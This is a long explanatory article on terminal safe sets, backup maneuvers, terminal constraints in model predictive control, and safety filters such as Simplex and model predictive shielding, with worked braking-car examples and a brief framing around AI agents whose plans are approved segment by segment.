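# Terminal safe sets and backup maneuvers as requirements on each executed plan segment

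## What it means to end each plan segment with a fallback

Many systems carry out a long plan in parts. A self-driving car plans a few seconds of motion, drives a fraction of a second of it and plans again. An airline crew checks weather and fuel before flying on past the last nearby airport. A program that books a trip may pay for the flight before it looks for a hotel. A plan segment is the part that a person or program approves and the system carries out before the next review or replanning. The nominal plan is what the system will do if nothing goes wrong. A fallback is any prepared course of action that brings the system to a safe state if it abandons the nominal plan.

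The rule connecting these terms is that a system may begin a segment only if the segment ends in a state from which a known fallback exists. Control engineers write this as a mathematical constraint on the planner's last predicted state. Automated driving, crewed spaceflight, airline operations, reactor design and transactional software all have versions of it, some much stricter than others.

AI agents raise the same issue. An agent may spend hours editing a company's software, moving money or running laboratory equipment while a person or another program approves its plan one segment at a time. The approver has to decide whether every segment, or only some, must end where a known fallback still works. That depends on what counts as a fallback when the agent can change a bank balance or delete a file, whether anyone can check beforehand that the fallback works, and how much useful work the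 requirement would rule out.

### Why long plans run in segments

One reason to plan in segments is limited computing time. *Safe Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments* (Petti and Fraichard, 2005) studies a car-like robot among moving obstacles. The robot has to decide within a bounded time because an obstacle may hit it while it computes, and in most real situations that time is too short to work out a complete route to the goal. Another reason is that forecasts soon become unreliable. Predicting where pedestrians will be in a minute is mostly wasted effort, since they will have changed course by then. The companion paper, *Partial Motion Planning Framework for Reactive Planning within Dynamic Environments*, bases the planning time on whichever is shorter, the time the robot has to decide or the time its forecasts stay valid.

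Their planner ran in one-second cycles, each starting with a new forecast of the obstacles. It then searched for motions starting from the state the robot would be in at the end of the cycle, when it output the best partial route it had found. Model predictive control, a standard method for steering machines by repeated optimization, uses the same loop. The controller predicts over a limited time, called the horizon, applies only the first action of its plan, measures the new state and solves the problem again. The horizon is therefore usually longer than the executed segment.

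Limited sensing is another reason to plan in segments, because a vehicle that discovers its surroundings as it moves has no map from which to plan the whole trip.

Replanning can correct the system's course only if a good option is available, and route planners do not automatically provide one. In *Multi-Agent gatekeeper* (2025), which presents a planning method for urban air traffic, the definition of a nominal trajectory explicitly allows it to break safety limits or end in a state from which the aircraft cannot recover.

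### A car that is already too close

A car travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) that can brake at 5 m/s² needs 20/5 = 4 seconds to stop. In that time it covers v²/2b = 400/10 = 40 m, where v is the speed and b is the braking rate. Suppose the brakes act at once, barriers on both sides rule out steering, and a wall blocks the road 50 m ahead.

A planner with a one-second horizon plans to hold the speed. During that second the car travels 20 m and touches nothing, so the segment passes a collision check. But the car is now 30 m from the wall and needs 40 m to stop. Even under full braking, it hits the wall at 10 m/s. At the start of the segment the car could have stopped with 10 m to spare, but after half a second the gap had shrunk to 40 m, and beyond that point it could no longer stop in time. Roboticists call the car's state at the end of this segment an inevitable collision state, meaning that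 no collision has happened yet but every possible continuation leads to one.

The braking rate in the example is ordinary. *Stopping distances in the Highway Code are wrong*, an article in the mathematics magazine Chalkdust, reprints the braking distances that British learner drivers memorize, such as 24 m from 40 mph and 38 m from 50 mph. These imply a deceleration of about 6.6 m/s², though the article argues that the official distances are too short. The same table also lists a "thinking distance", which would be a little over 13 m at 20 m/s. The example omits it to keep the numbers round.

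A longer horizon reduces the problem but removes it only if the horizon covers a complete stop. A planner that predicts three seconds ahead would still accept a gap of 38 m. Three seconds of full braking would use 37.5 m of that gap and leave the car half a metre from the wall, still moving at 5 m/s. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (Derajić, 2026) makes the general point that lengthening the horizon postpones the difficulty and requires more computation. The planner lacks a condition on the state in which its prediction ends.

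### The terms, applied to the car

A state is the set of quantities that describe the system at one moment. For the car, the gap d to the wall and the speed v are enough.

The safe set contains the states that violate no safety limit now. Here that means every state with d ≥ 0, if d already includes a small margin. The car 30 m from the wall at 20 m/s is in the safe set, but meeting the limits now does not guarantee that some action will keep it within them later. Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, give this as the reason safety has to rest on invariance.

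A control invariant set is a set of states in which some permitted action always keeps the system inside the set. For the car, the states with d ≥ v²/10 form such a set. Under full braking, the gap d and v²/10 both shrink at the rate v, so a car that satisfies the inequality keeps satisfying it until it stops. Derajić derives the same parabola for a robot approaching a wall and shows that the set it bounds is the largest control invariant set that avoids collision, called the viability kernel. The states in which the car is stopped short of the wall form a smaller control invariant set, since a car with its brakes on stays where it is.

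A terminal safe set is a control invariant set inside the safe set in which a plan or its fallback must end. The designer chooses this set and may make it small. A backup maneuver or backup policy is a fallback given as a definite sequence of actions or as a control rule that produces one; for the car, it is "brake at 5 m/s² until stationary". *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) requires a backup policy to keep the system in the terminal set once it is there, and to bring it there from some surrounding region within a fixed time without leaving the safe set. The fixed time limits which states the policy can handle. If the terminal set consists of stationary cars, a policy with one second can stop only cars moving at 5 m/s or less, while one with four seconds can stop a car moving at 20 m/s, given enough room.

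A terminal safe set lets a planner guarantee safety for all future time by checking only a finite stretch of trajectory. For the car, one second at constant speed followed by four seconds of braking requires five seconds of prediction. If the car is then stationary and clear of the wall, nothing later needs checking. *Online Safety under Multiple Constraints and Input Bounds using gatekeeper* (2025) proves in general that a trajectory is safe for all future time if it joins a piece of the nominal plan to a backup ending in such a set. The guarantee depends on the model being accurate, so it no longer holds if the road is icy and the car cannot brake at the assumed 5 m/s².

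Papers differ in what they call a "safe set". Kim and colleagues use the term for the states that meet the limits now. Derajić calls those states the constraint set and reserves "safe set" for control invariant sets. The car 30 m from the wall is therefore in the safe set under Kim's usage but outside it under Derajić's.

### Three strengths of the rule

"End every segment safely" can mean three different things.

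The plainest reading is that each segment must end in a state that is safe indefinitely, which for a car means standing still. Stopping from 20 m/s takes at least four seconds, so a planner that works in one-second segments could never let the car exceed 5 m/s at the start of one. The Highway Code's *Box junctions* has a similar rule for British drivers, who must not enter the marked box until the exit is clear unless they are waiting to turn right. The driver has to know of an acceptable place to stop before setting off.

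A vehicle can remain safe indefinitely while moving. In *Receding Horizon Path Planning with Implicit Safety Guarantees*, Schouwenaars, How and Feron use the term "basis state" for a state or motion in which a vehicle can remain for an unlimited time. A helicopter can hover, and an airplane, which cannot hover, can circle. They simulated a small aircraft that had to fly at between 2 and 4 m/s, could turn at 30 degrees per second and detected obstacles within 30 m. With an ordinary six-second horizon, it flew into a dead end too narrow to turn around in and crashed after 17 seconds. When every plan had to end in a loiter circle clear of obstacles, the aircraft avoided the dead end and reached its destination in 33 seconds.

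Under a looser reading, a fallback only has to exist from the end state. The car may finish the segment at full speed if at least 40 m of clear road remain. A one-second segment at 20 m/s is then acceptable if the wall is 60 m away at the start, but not if it is 50 m away. The aircraft planner also worked this way. It optimized the first three seconds of each plan and used the other three to establish that a path into a loiter circle existed, so the aircraft could still be manoeuvring hard at the three-second mark. This version reduces speed far less than a requirement to stop, and it gives the same protection as long as the fallback works when needed.

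The remaining version requires a fallback at every moment of the segment. The Highway Code's *General rules, techniques and advice for all drivers and riders* contains the same requirement for drivers, who should keep to a speed at which they can stop well within the distance they can see to be clear. In fog that hides everything beyond 30 m, the example car would have to stay below about 17 m/s throughout the segment.

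This at first seems to add nothing to a fallback from the end state. Petti and Fraichard proved that if a trajectory is free of collisions and its last state is not an inevitable collision state, then no state along it is one either. If some state in the middle were an inevitable collision state, every continuation from it would end in a collision, including the one that completes the segment and carries out the fallback from the end. But that continuation is safe, so no such state exists. In the wall example the two versions are equivalent, and 60 m of clear road is enough for both.

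The proof assumes that the system can finish the segment. This assumption matters if the wall is replaced by a railway crossing, with rails from 50 m to 58 m ahead, no train due for some time, and clear road beyond. The car again holds 20 m/s for one second. If it brakes at the start of the segment, it stops 10 m short of the rails. If it brakes at the end, it rolls over them and stops 2 m past. If it brakes between 0.5 and 0.9 seconds into the segment, it stops on the rails. During those 0.4 seconds, the car could still reach safety by continuing and braking later, but not if it is abandoning the plan because a fault has locked the brakes, or if its emergency system can only stop at once.

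The Highway Code's *Road works, level crossings and tramways* covers both situations. Drivers must not go onto a crossing until the road on the other side is clear, and a driver who has already passed the white line when the amber light comes on should keep going. If a car breaks down on the rails, the driver should instead get everyone out and clear of the crossing, telephone the signal operator, and move the vehicle only if there is time. A safe end state would not have helped that driver either, because a plan to park beyond the rails still crosses them.

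The choice between the two looser versions depends on what might interrupt a segment. If only new information can interrupt it, and the system can always finish the segment, checking the end state is enough. *R3R* (2025), a method for preventing collisions among several moving agents, relies on this. Each agent follows a committed trajectory that already includes its backup, and replaces it only after validating a new one. If the system itself may fail partway, the check must also cover fallbacks that start partway through the segment and use only the equipment that would still be working.

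### Five kinds of fallback

A car's obvious fallback is to stop and stay stopped. An airplane cannot stand still, so it flies a loiter circle instead. The weakness of stopping is that something else may still hit the stationary vehicle. Bouraine, Fraichard and colleagues point out in *Passively Safe Partial Motion Planning for Mobile Robots with Limited Field-of-Views* that nobody can guarantee a robot will avoid every collision among moving obstacles whose future behaviour is unknown. They settle for a weaker guarantee, which Fraichard and Bouraine state in *Provably Safe Navigation for Mobile Robots with Limited Field-of-Views in Dynamic Environments*: if a collision is inevitable, the robot will be at rest when it happens. This guarantee is very useful in a warehouse but less so on a motorway at night.

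A vehicle that returns or diverts travels to a known place of safety, either its starting point or somewhere off its planned route. An airliner that loses an engine over the ocean does this. The fallback requires working propulsion, fuel and time. It can become unavailable while the nominal plan is still going well, because each kilometre flown may take the aircraft further from the nearest runway.

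A system can also abort to another goal. A spacecraft that loses some thrust during ascent may be unable to reach its planned orbit but still have enough speed for a lower one, where the crew can stay while they decide what to do. By then, turning back could be more dangerous than going on. The planner must work out the substitute goal in advance because there is little time to design one during the ascent.

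Doing nothing is a fallback only when the physical situation keeps the system safe without any action, power or decision. Engineers call such a system passively safe. A parked car is passively safe, but the car at 20 m/s is not, because it would roll into the wall if the driver released the controls. A spacecraft approaching a station can be passively safe even while moving, if its path would miss the station with the engines off. Someone has to choose that path beforehand, and it may be slower than the direct one.

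Undoing reverses completed steps. It suits software, where a database can often restore a record exactly as it was. Many actions allow only compensation, a new action that offsets the effect of an earlier one without restoring the exact earlier state. A travel company can refund a cancelled flight, but the seat may since have gone to another passenger and the fare may have risen. An email that someone has read is even harder to offset, since the sender can only follow it with a correction.

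## Terminal constraints in model predictive control

In model predictive control, the controller replans at every step and applies only the first action of each plan. The requirement to keep a fallback is one constraint in the optimization problem it solves at each step, over a horizon of N steps. Grüne traces the method to 1963 in *Nominal Model Predictive Control*. It first succeeded in chemical plants in the 1970s, because they changed slowly enough for the computers of the time to keep up.

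### The optimization problem

Let f be the model, so that a system in state x that takes action u moves to the state f(x, u). At each step the controller looks for actions u(0), u(1), …, u(N−1) that minimize

ℓ(x(0), u(0)) + ℓ(x(1), u(1)) + … + ℓ(x(N−1), u(N−1)) + F(x(N))

subject to these conditions:

- x(0) is the measured state.
- x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k)) at every step.
- Every action u(k) is within the system's limits, and every state x(k) is in the safe set S.
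- The last state x(N) is in the terminal set T, which lies inside S.

The stage cost ℓ is the penalty for taking a given action in a given state for one step. The terminal cost F represents the cost of everything after the horizon. The problem is feasible if at least one sequence of actions meets all the conditions, whatever its total cost.

Without a terminal set, the last condition only requires x(N) to be in S. Suppose the example car plans over a one-second horizon, with N = 10 steps of 0.1 s. It can hold its speed or brake at up to 5 m/s². The stage cost is (speed − 20)² and F is zero, so the optimal plan keeps to 20 m/s. The car starts 60 m from the wall.

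The controller holds 20 m/s until the gap is 20 m, because until then the car would not reach the wall within another second at that speed. At 18 m the optimizer still finds a plan, since the car travels only 17.5 m in a full second of braking. One step later it finds none, because even after 0.1 s of full braking the car is 16 m from the wall at 19.5 m/s and would travel 17 m in another second of braking. The controller therefore reports a problem 1.2 seconds after the gap fell to 40 m, the last point at which the car could have stopped. The car hits the wall at just under 15 m/s.

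Now let T be the car's control invariant set, the states with v² ≤ 10·gap. The first plan is unchanged, because one second at constant speed ends 40 m from the wall with v² = 400 = 10·40. At a gap of 58 m the plan must brake in its last 0.1 s, and at 50 m in its last half second. The car executes only the first 0.1 s of each plan, so it keeps its speed until the gap is 40 m. The whole plan is then full braking, and the car stops just short of the wall. If the car had started 39 m away, the first optimization would have had no solution.

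### Why a feasible plan leads to another

The car avoided the failure because each feasible problem guaranteed that the next would be feasible. This property is called recursive feasibility. Its proof uses a terminal controller κ, a rule that keeps the system inside T once it is there. Such a rule exists because T is control invariant.

1. The controller has a plan u(0), …, u(N−1) that meets every condition and ends at x(N) in T.
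2. It applies u(0), and the system moves to x(1) as the model predicted.
3. Drop u(0) from the plan and keep u(1), …, u(N−1). These actions take the system through x(2), x(3) and so on to x(N), all of which passed the checks in the old plan.
4. Append one action from the terminal controller, κ(x(N)). It is within the system's limits, and the state it leads to is again in T.
5. The result is a plan of N actions that starts at x(1) and meets every condition, so the new problem is feasible.

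The same argument applies at every later step. Rawlings, Mayne and Diehl (2017), in *Model Predictive Control*, conclude that a controller that can solve its first problem can solve all the later ones. They add that disturbances or an inaccurate model may destroy this property, which is why robust versions of the method exist. Grüne credits a 2000 survey by Mayne, Rawlings, Rao and Scokaert with the now-standard framework for feasibility and stability under terminal constraints.

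### What the terminal cost adds

Recursive feasibility keeps the system within its limits but does not ensure that it reaches its target. For example, a car parked a kilometre short of its destination has a feasible plan at every step, which is to stay parked. Control engineers also want stability, which means that the system should settle at its target and a small push away from it should have only a small effect.

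The standard way to get this is a condition on the terminal cost. For every state x in T there must be an action u that keeps the system in T and satisfies

F(f(x, u)) ≤ F(x) − ℓ(x, u).

Each step inside T must therefore lower the terminal cost by at least that step's cost. Summing this inequality over all later steps shows that F(x) is at least the total cost of running the terminal controller from x forever.

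Compared with the plan it replaces, the plan built in the proof omits the stage cost of the action already taken. It also replaces F(x(N)) with one more stage cost and a new terminal cost, which by the inequality add up to no more than F(x(N)). Its total cost is therefore lower by at least the stage cost of the step just executed, and the optimizer will find a plan at least as good. Since the total cost is never negative, it cannot keep falling by a fixed amount, so the stage cost of each executed step must shrink towards zero. If ℓ is small only near the target, the system must approach the target.

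Rawlings and colleagues use a system simple enough to check by hand. Its state x is a single number, the action u lies between −1 and 1, the next state is x + u, and the stage cost is ½(x² + u²). The target is x = 0. Let the terminal set T be the interval from −2 to 2, the terminal controller be u = −x/2, and the terminal cost F be x². A step inside T then halves x, which lowers F by ¾x² at a stage cost of ⅝x², so the condition holds. With a horizon of N = 2 and a start at x = 4, the only plan that reaches T applies −1 twice. It passes through 4, 3 and 2 and costs 8.5 + 5 + 4 = 17.5. One step later, the shifted plan passes through 3, 2 and 1 and costs 5 + 2.5 + 1 = 8.5. The total has fallen by 9, slightly more than the executed step's cost of 8.5.

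### The end of the horizon and the rest of the old plan

The terminal constraint applies to the last predicted state, which the system seldom reaches. Suppose the terminal set T contains only states in which the car is stationary, and the horizon is five seconds. Every plan then ends with the car at rest, even on an open road. But the car follows only the first tenth of a second of each plan before receiving a new plan that stops slightly further ahead, so it may drive for hours without braking.

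Chen and Allgöwer (1998), in *A Quasi-Infinite Horizon Nonlinear Model Predictive Control Scheme with Guaranteed Stability*, likewise use the terminal controller only to compute the terminal set and terminal cost beforehand. The running system never switches to it, and the predictive controller keeps optimizing both inside and outside the terminal set.

The stop at the end of the plan matters when planning fails. If the optimizer runs out of time or finds no solution, the system can fall back on the unexecuted part of the previous plan, followed by the terminal controller, without further search. For example, if a car plans to hold 20 m/s for one second and then brake, and has executed 0.1 seconds of that plan when planning fails, the fallback keeps it at 20 m/s for another 0.9 seconds before braking.

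Controllers for nonlinear systems routinely rely on the remainder of the previous plan. Their optimization problems usually have many local minima, so the optimizer may not find the best plan. Rawlings and colleagues describe an algorithm that starts each search from the old plan, shifted by one step and completed with a terminal action. If the search finds nothing better in the time available, the controller uses the shifted plan. Chen and Allgöwer likewise point out that their stability guarantee requires plans to be feasible but not optimal. The hard part is finding the first feasible plan.

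### Executing several steps before replanning

A system may execute m of its N planned steps before it replans. The proof still works if we drop the first m actions, keep the other N − m, and append m actions from the terminal controller. Any m up to N is acceptable because the terminal controller can keep the system in T indefinitely. The predicted cost then falls by at least the cost of the m executed steps. Chen and Allgöwer prove their result in this form, for an interval of continuous time between measurements. They require the interval to be short if the appended action is held constant, because a constant action may carry the system out of the terminal set when a controller that kept responding would keep it inside.

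A larger m places a tighter limit on where an executed segment can end, because the system must still be able to reach T in the remaining N − m steps. For the car with the five-second horizon, suppose the terminal set contains only stationary states. If the car executes one second of each plan, it has four seconds left to brake, so the segment may end at up to 20 m/s. If it executes three seconds, the segment must end at 10 m/s or less. If it executes all five, the car must be stationary at the end of every segment. Requiring a segment to end in a safe state is therefore the same constraint as requiring a fallback from its end, except that the whole plan is executed instead of part of it.

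Longer segments also delay corrections. The system acts on a new measurement only every m steps, so errors in the model have longer to build up.

### How engineers build a terminal set

The simplest terminal set is a single equilibrium point. It is control invariant because the system can stay there, and the terminal cost can be zero. But every plan has to reach that exact point within the horizon, which excludes many starting states. Chen and Allgöwer add that in a nonlinear problem, an optimizer would need infinitely many iterations to reach the point exactly, and that reaching it only approximately loses the stability guarantee close to the target.

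Their alternative is a region around the target, which they build in four steps before the controller runs:

1. Approximate the system near the target by a linear one and design a linear controller for it.
2. Solve a matrix equation for a quadratic terminal cost. Its level sets are ellipses around the target.
3. Find the largest ellipse in which the linear controller stays within the limits on the actions.
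4. Shrink that ellipse until the error in the linear approximation is too small to upset the decrease in cost.

The last step leaves the region unchanged for a linear system but can remove almost all of it for a nonlinear one. In the paper's test case, an unstable system with two state variables, the ellipse from step 3 had size 12.5 on the scale of the terminal cost. A simple sufficient test for step 4 cut this to 0.025. A more careful test allowed 0.7, or about 6% of the original area. The region gets smaller as the system becomes more strongly nonlinear.

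A third way is to store trajectories known to end safely. If a robot once moved from some state to rest without breaking a limit, and the surroundings have not changed, the states along that path form a control invariant set, because from each state the robot can repeat the recorded action to reach the next. The states from which a system can come to rest within a given number of steps, by any path, form a larger control invariant set. For the car, this is the set v² ≤ 10·gap, excluding states that need more steps to stop.

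The car's set fits in one inequality because the car has two state variables and one way to stop. Schoellig and colleagues note that the classical method for computing such sets finds a value at every point of a grid over the state space, so the amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of state variables. At 100 points per variable, the car needs 10,000 values, and a robot arm with three joints, which has six state variables, needs a trillion. Sets bounded by flat faces are common in the research literature, but Mayne (2015), in *Robust and Stochastic MPC*, says that nobody can compute them reliably for large problems, and industrial controllers may have hundreds of state variables.

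A larger terminal set can make up for a shorter horizon, and vice versa. With the terminal set v² ≤ 10·gap, the car would be safe with a one-step horizon. If the set contains only states in which the car is stationary, the horizon must be long enough for the car to stop.

### Working with an approximate set

When engineers cannot compute the exact set, they can train a neural network to approximate it. The approximation may not be control invariant, because it can contain states from which no action keeps the system inside the set. In that case, step 4 of the proof fails.

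*Parallel-Constraint Model Predictive Control* (Fontanari, Lunardi and colleagues, 2025) reduces the dependence on the last predicted state. If any predicted state, say the twelfth, is in the learned safe set, the system has a safe course for at least twelve steps. The controller solves many versions of the problem in parallel, each requiring the state to be in the set at a different step, and uses the solution for which that step is latest. If no version has a solution, it continues with the old plan. Before that plan runs out, the controller aborts the task. The robot then continues to the state in the safe set while a second processor computes a way to come to rest from there.

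They simulated a three-joint arm reaching for a position close to a joint limit, with 500 runs for each controller. The network estimated the highest joint speed from which the arm could still stop, and they reduced this estimate by a safety margin. With a 15% margin, the parallel controller completed 11.6 percentage points more tasks than the group's earlier method, which solved a single problem, and failed slightly less often. With a 2% margin, it completed 4 points more tasks but failed 1.8 points more often. Both methods did better at every margin than a controller with no terminal condition.

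The results for aborted tasks are less reassuring, since the abort procedure failed 91% of the time with the 2% margin and 37% with the 15% margin. Overall failures fell from 13.4% to 1.8% of runs as the margin grew. The simulations also assumed that the second processor could compute the stop within one 5-millisecond step, which it cannot yet do. So a plan that ends in an approximate terminal set may have no working fallback. In this experiment, the margin's width affected safety more than the choice between the two methods.

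### Whether a terminal constraint is necessary

Many working controllers have no terminal constraint, and some theorists argue that a long enough horizon makes one unnecessary. According to Grüne, the stage cost must penalize distance from the target, and the total cost of reaching the target must be bounded by a multiple of the cost of one step. If both conditions hold and the horizon is long enough, the predicted cost falls at every step, though by less than the full cost of that step.

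Schulze Darup and Cannon (2015), in *A missing link between nonlinear MPC schemes with guaranteed stability*, give a formula for how long that is:

N > ln β / (ln β − ln(β − 1)).

Here β is at least 2. It grows with the ratio of total cost to one-step cost, and with the cost of the worst starting state the controller must handle. For β = 2 the formula gives a horizon of 2 steps, for β = 10 it gives 22, and for β = 100 it gives 459. These horizons are sufficient, but shorter ones may work in practice.

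With a longer horizon, the controller minimizes something closer to the true long-run cost. A terminal constraint can force a plan to reach the terminal set T quickly, which may make the predicted cost much higher than the best achievable. But a terminal set allows a short horizon. In Chen and Allgöwer's test, the controller with a terminal region was stable with a horizon of 1.5 time units. Without the region and its terminal cost, the system was unstable at that horizon, and they had to raise it to 3.5 by trial and error. The longer horizon took 1.8 to 2.7 times as much computing time, although they acknowledge that practitioners have ways to reduce this. A third controller, whose plans had to reach the equilibrium point exactly, found no feasible plan from four of the six starting states, even with the longer horizon.

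Hard limits on the state strengthen the case for a terminal constraint. Mayne restates his 2013 result that a controller that must respect such limits and remain recursively feasible needs a control invariant terminal constraint, either explicit or implicit. Rawlings and colleagues connect this to the idea that a longer horizon should never make a solvable problem unsolvable. With a horizon of zero steps, the feasible states are those already in the terminal set T, and with one step, they are those that can move into T. For the second set to contain the first, every state in T must have an action that keeps the system in T, which is the definition of control invariance. Without a terminal constraint, T is the whole safe set S, which for the car is not control invariant because it includes inevitable collision states.

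Much of the disagreement disappears if the terminal constraint can be implicit. A long horizon works when the optimal plan ends in a control invariant set even though no constraint requires it to. Grüne assumes that such a set exists around the target, but the designer does not need to know it. For a car that never exceeds 20 m/s, a horizon of 4.1 seconds is enough. Whatever the first 0.1-second action is, the plan must then avoid the wall for four more seconds, which is possible only if the car can still stop.

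In *On the Stability of Constrained MPC Without Terminal Constraint*, Limon, Alamo and colleagues (2006) instead obtain an implicit constraint by deleting the terminal constraint and multiplying the terminal cost by a weight of at least 1. Suppose T contains the states with F(x) ≤ a, and every step outside T costs more than c. They show that if the optimal plan ends outside T, all its earlier states are outside T too, so it costs more than N·c plus the weight times a. If any plan from a given start costs less than that, the optimal plan from that start must end in T. Raising the weight enlarges the region of such starts until it is practically as large as with the explicit constraint. In the one-number system above, with N = 3 and a start at x = 4, a weight of 10/3 is sufficient. But a heavily weighted terminal cost is a poor estimate of the real remaining cost, which worsens performance,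 so they suggest lowering the weight as the system approaches its target.

With either route, the designer still has to analyse the terminal set. Limon and colleagues need T and F to choose the weight. Schulze Darup and Cannon observe that systematic ways to check the long-horizon conditions were lacking, and provide one by calculating β from a terminal set and terminal cost. The controller can run without the set, but a designer who wants a guarantee will usually have to compute one first. For a system with hard safety limits, the long-horizon results therefore offer a different way to meet the requirement, but they do not show that it can be dropped.

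### Softened constraints

Schoellig and colleagues describe invariant sets as a common kind of constraint in model predictive control, and predictive safety filters use the same terminal condition to check another controller's actions. According to Mayne, the process industries, the largest users of model predictive control, mostly leave out the terminal constraint and avoid hard limits on the state, because an unmodelled effect could make the optimization problem infeasible and the plant would then need a separate recovery mechanism. He sees no sense in leaving out only the terminal constraint while keeping other hard limits.

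Their usual substitute is a soft constraint. The optimizer may exceed a limit by some amount, called the slack, but the objective includes a penalty that grows with the slack. In convex problems, where every local minimum is global, a large enough penalty ensures that slack appears only when the original limits cannot be met. Otherwise, the softened problem has the same solution as the original. Softening therefore does not change the solution as long as the recursive feasibility proof holds.

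Hard and soft constraints behave differently when the proof fails because the model was wrong or the terminal set was only approximate. With a hard constraint, the optimizer returns an error, which can trigger the rest of the old plan, whereas with a soft one it returns a new plan that breaks the limit. Fontanari and colleagues point out that slack on the terminal constraint gives up recursive feasibility and safety, since the system may leave the terminal set and later the safe set. A chemical plant that runs slightly above its preferred temperature can often cool down again. But if the example car is moving at 20 m/s with a gap of 38 m and all its limits are soft, the optimizer returns a plan at every step and the car still hits the wall at 4.5 m/s.

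## Checking a backup maneuver before every step

A terminal constraint needs a planner that solves an optimization problem. A human pilot does not solve one, and neither does a neural network trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by a numerical reward), which just outputs an action. Schoellig and colleagues list no intrinsic safety guarantee for networks that learn this way without a model of the system. Engineers can leave such a planner unchanged and place a safety filter between it and the machine. The filter passes, alters or replaces each action so that a fallback remains available.

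### The Simplex architecture

The idea grew out of attempts to upgrade software in running factories. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a plant that never installed an improvement its own researchers had demonstrated, because the last attempt to change the control code had stopped production. The standard protection against faults was to run the same software on several computers and use the majority's output. But the copies share the same design errors, and voting hinders upgrades. If a minority of the computers run the new version, the others outvote it, and if a majority run it, one bug can shut down the plant.

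The Simplex architecture uses two controllers, which may produce different outputs as long as both meet the same basic requirements. The complex controller normally runs the plant, and a simple, verified one takes over if the complex one behaves incorrectly.

In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha calls this principle "using simplicity to control complexity" and explains it with a sorting example, in which a fast program is too complicated to verify but a slow one is proven correct. A small verified component stops the fast program from adding, deleting or changing items, then checks in one pass that the output is in order. If the output is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list, so the result is correct whatever is wrong with the fast program.

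Control commands are harder to check, because often nobody can tell whether a command is the right one. Sha instead checks the state that the command leads to, and allows the command if the simple controller could still stabilize the system from there. His example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated controller written for that aircraft and a secondary one derived from the older Boeing 747. The aircraft should stay within the conditions that the secondary controller can handle while the sophisticated one is in use.

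This works only if faults in the complex component cannot corrupt the simple controller or the switching logic, because a planner that could rewrite its own filter would not be constrained by it. Sha also requires the simple controller to run on time and to work correctly under every fault the designers have assumed.

The filter does not depend on how the planner works. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022) point out in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* that engineers therefore do not have to verify the filter again when the planner changes or becomes more complex. Hobbs and colleagues still want some confidence that the planner itself is safe, and do not offer the filter as a substitute.

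### Model predictive shielding

A Simplex switch must determine whether the simple controller can handle a given state. Checking every state in advance leads to the same growth in computation as finding an exact terminal set, and obstacles in new surroundings add state variables. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (Bastani, 2019) avoids this by checking only the state the system is about to enter.

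The backup policy has two parts. A recovery policy tries to bring the system into the terminal safe set, for example by stopping a running robot, and a second policy keeps it there. At every step, the shield does the following:

1. Take the action that the planner proposes and simulate one step with it.
2. From the resulting state, simulate the backup policy for up to N steps.
3. If the simulated path reaches the terminal safe set without first leaving the safe set, execute the proposed action.
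4. Otherwise, execute one step of the backup policy.

Bastani calls a state recoverable if the backup policy passes the test when started from that state. Suppose the example car's planner always proposes to hold 20 m/s, the backup is full braking and each step lasts 0.1 s. At a gap of 42 m, the shield accepts the proposal because the car can still stop from the next state, where the gap is 40 m. At 40 m, it rejects this and every later proposal and brakes, so the car stops just short of the wall. The predictive controller with a terminal constraint behaved the same way, but the shield needs only a simulation, not an optimizer.

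Braking from 20 m/s takes 40 steps. If the shield simulates only 30 steps of braking, it rejects any action that would leave the car moving faster than 15 m/s, even on an open road. A short horizon therefore makes the shield too cautious, whereas it caused the planner without a terminal set to crash. Bastani limits computing time in the same way, by having the shield treat a check that takes too long as failed.

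Bastani trains the recovery policy by reinforcement learning, but it can be any policy, because the shield relies on it only after simulating it from the state in question. A poor recovery policy makes the shield reject more actions but does not make the system unsafe. Only the policy that holds the system in the terminal safe set needs to be verified in advance.

### Why the shielded system stays safe

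Bastani proves by induction that if the model is exact and the system starts in the terminal safe set, then every state the system reaches is recoverable.

The starting state is recoverable because it is in the terminal safe set. Suppose the current state is recoverable. If the shield accepts the planner's action, the next state is recoverable because it has just passed the shield's test. If the shield rejects the action, it executes one step of the backup policy. The backup path from the current state leads safely into the terminal set, and the next state is one step further along that path. If the system is already in the terminal set, the backup policy keeps it there. The next state is therefore recoverable in every case. Since every recoverable state is in the safe set, the system never leaves the safe set.

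The proof holds for any planner, including a badly trained network or a random number generator. It requires an accurate model, although *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) uses a learned model and obtains a guarantee that holds with high probability.

Bastani tested the method in simulation on a cart that balances a pole. The cart had to move right while keeping the pole within 0.15 radians, or about 9 degrees, of vertical. He trained the planner on runs of 200 steps. In new runs of that length, the planner was safe without the shield, and adding the shield only reduced the distance travelled. When he extended the runs to 1,000 steps, the unshielded planner still covered a good distance, but almost none of the states it visited were safe, while all the states visited with the shield were safe.

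A third version had no recovery policy, so it could accept only actions that kept the system in the terminal safe set. It was also safe throughout, but the cart hardly moved. Requiring the system to stay in that set therefore restricted the cart's movement far more than requiring only that it be able to return.

### Searching for a later switch

Shielding checks only whether the backup would be safe after the next step, so it can stop a vehicle that could safely go on. In the earlier example, a car approaches a railway crossing at 20 m/s, with rails from 50 m to 58 m ahead. It may drive over the rails but not stop on them. After 0.4 seconds, braking one step later would stop the car on the rails, so the shield brakes immediately and the car stops 2 m short of them. The car never gets across because no single step can move its stopping point from one side of the rails to the other.

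In *gatekeeper*, Agrawal, Chen and Panagou (2022) make the switching time a variable. Their method simulates candidates that follow a nominal trajectory, several seconds long, for different lengths of time before switching to the backup. It can commit to the candidate with the latest switch among those that stay safe and end in the terminal safe set. If it finds no valid candidate at a later update, the system keeps following the last committed trajectory, including the backup. At the crossing, a search over the next second finds that the car can hold its speed for the full second and then stop 2 m beyond the rails.

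The search is fast because it covers a single number. For a formation of aircraft avoiding obstacles and weapon ranges, *Online Safety under Multiple Constraints and Input Bounds using gatekeeper* reports near-optimal solutions in 1% of the time a general-purpose optimizer needed. Agrawal and colleagues tested the original method on a real quadrotor that detected obstacles as it flew.

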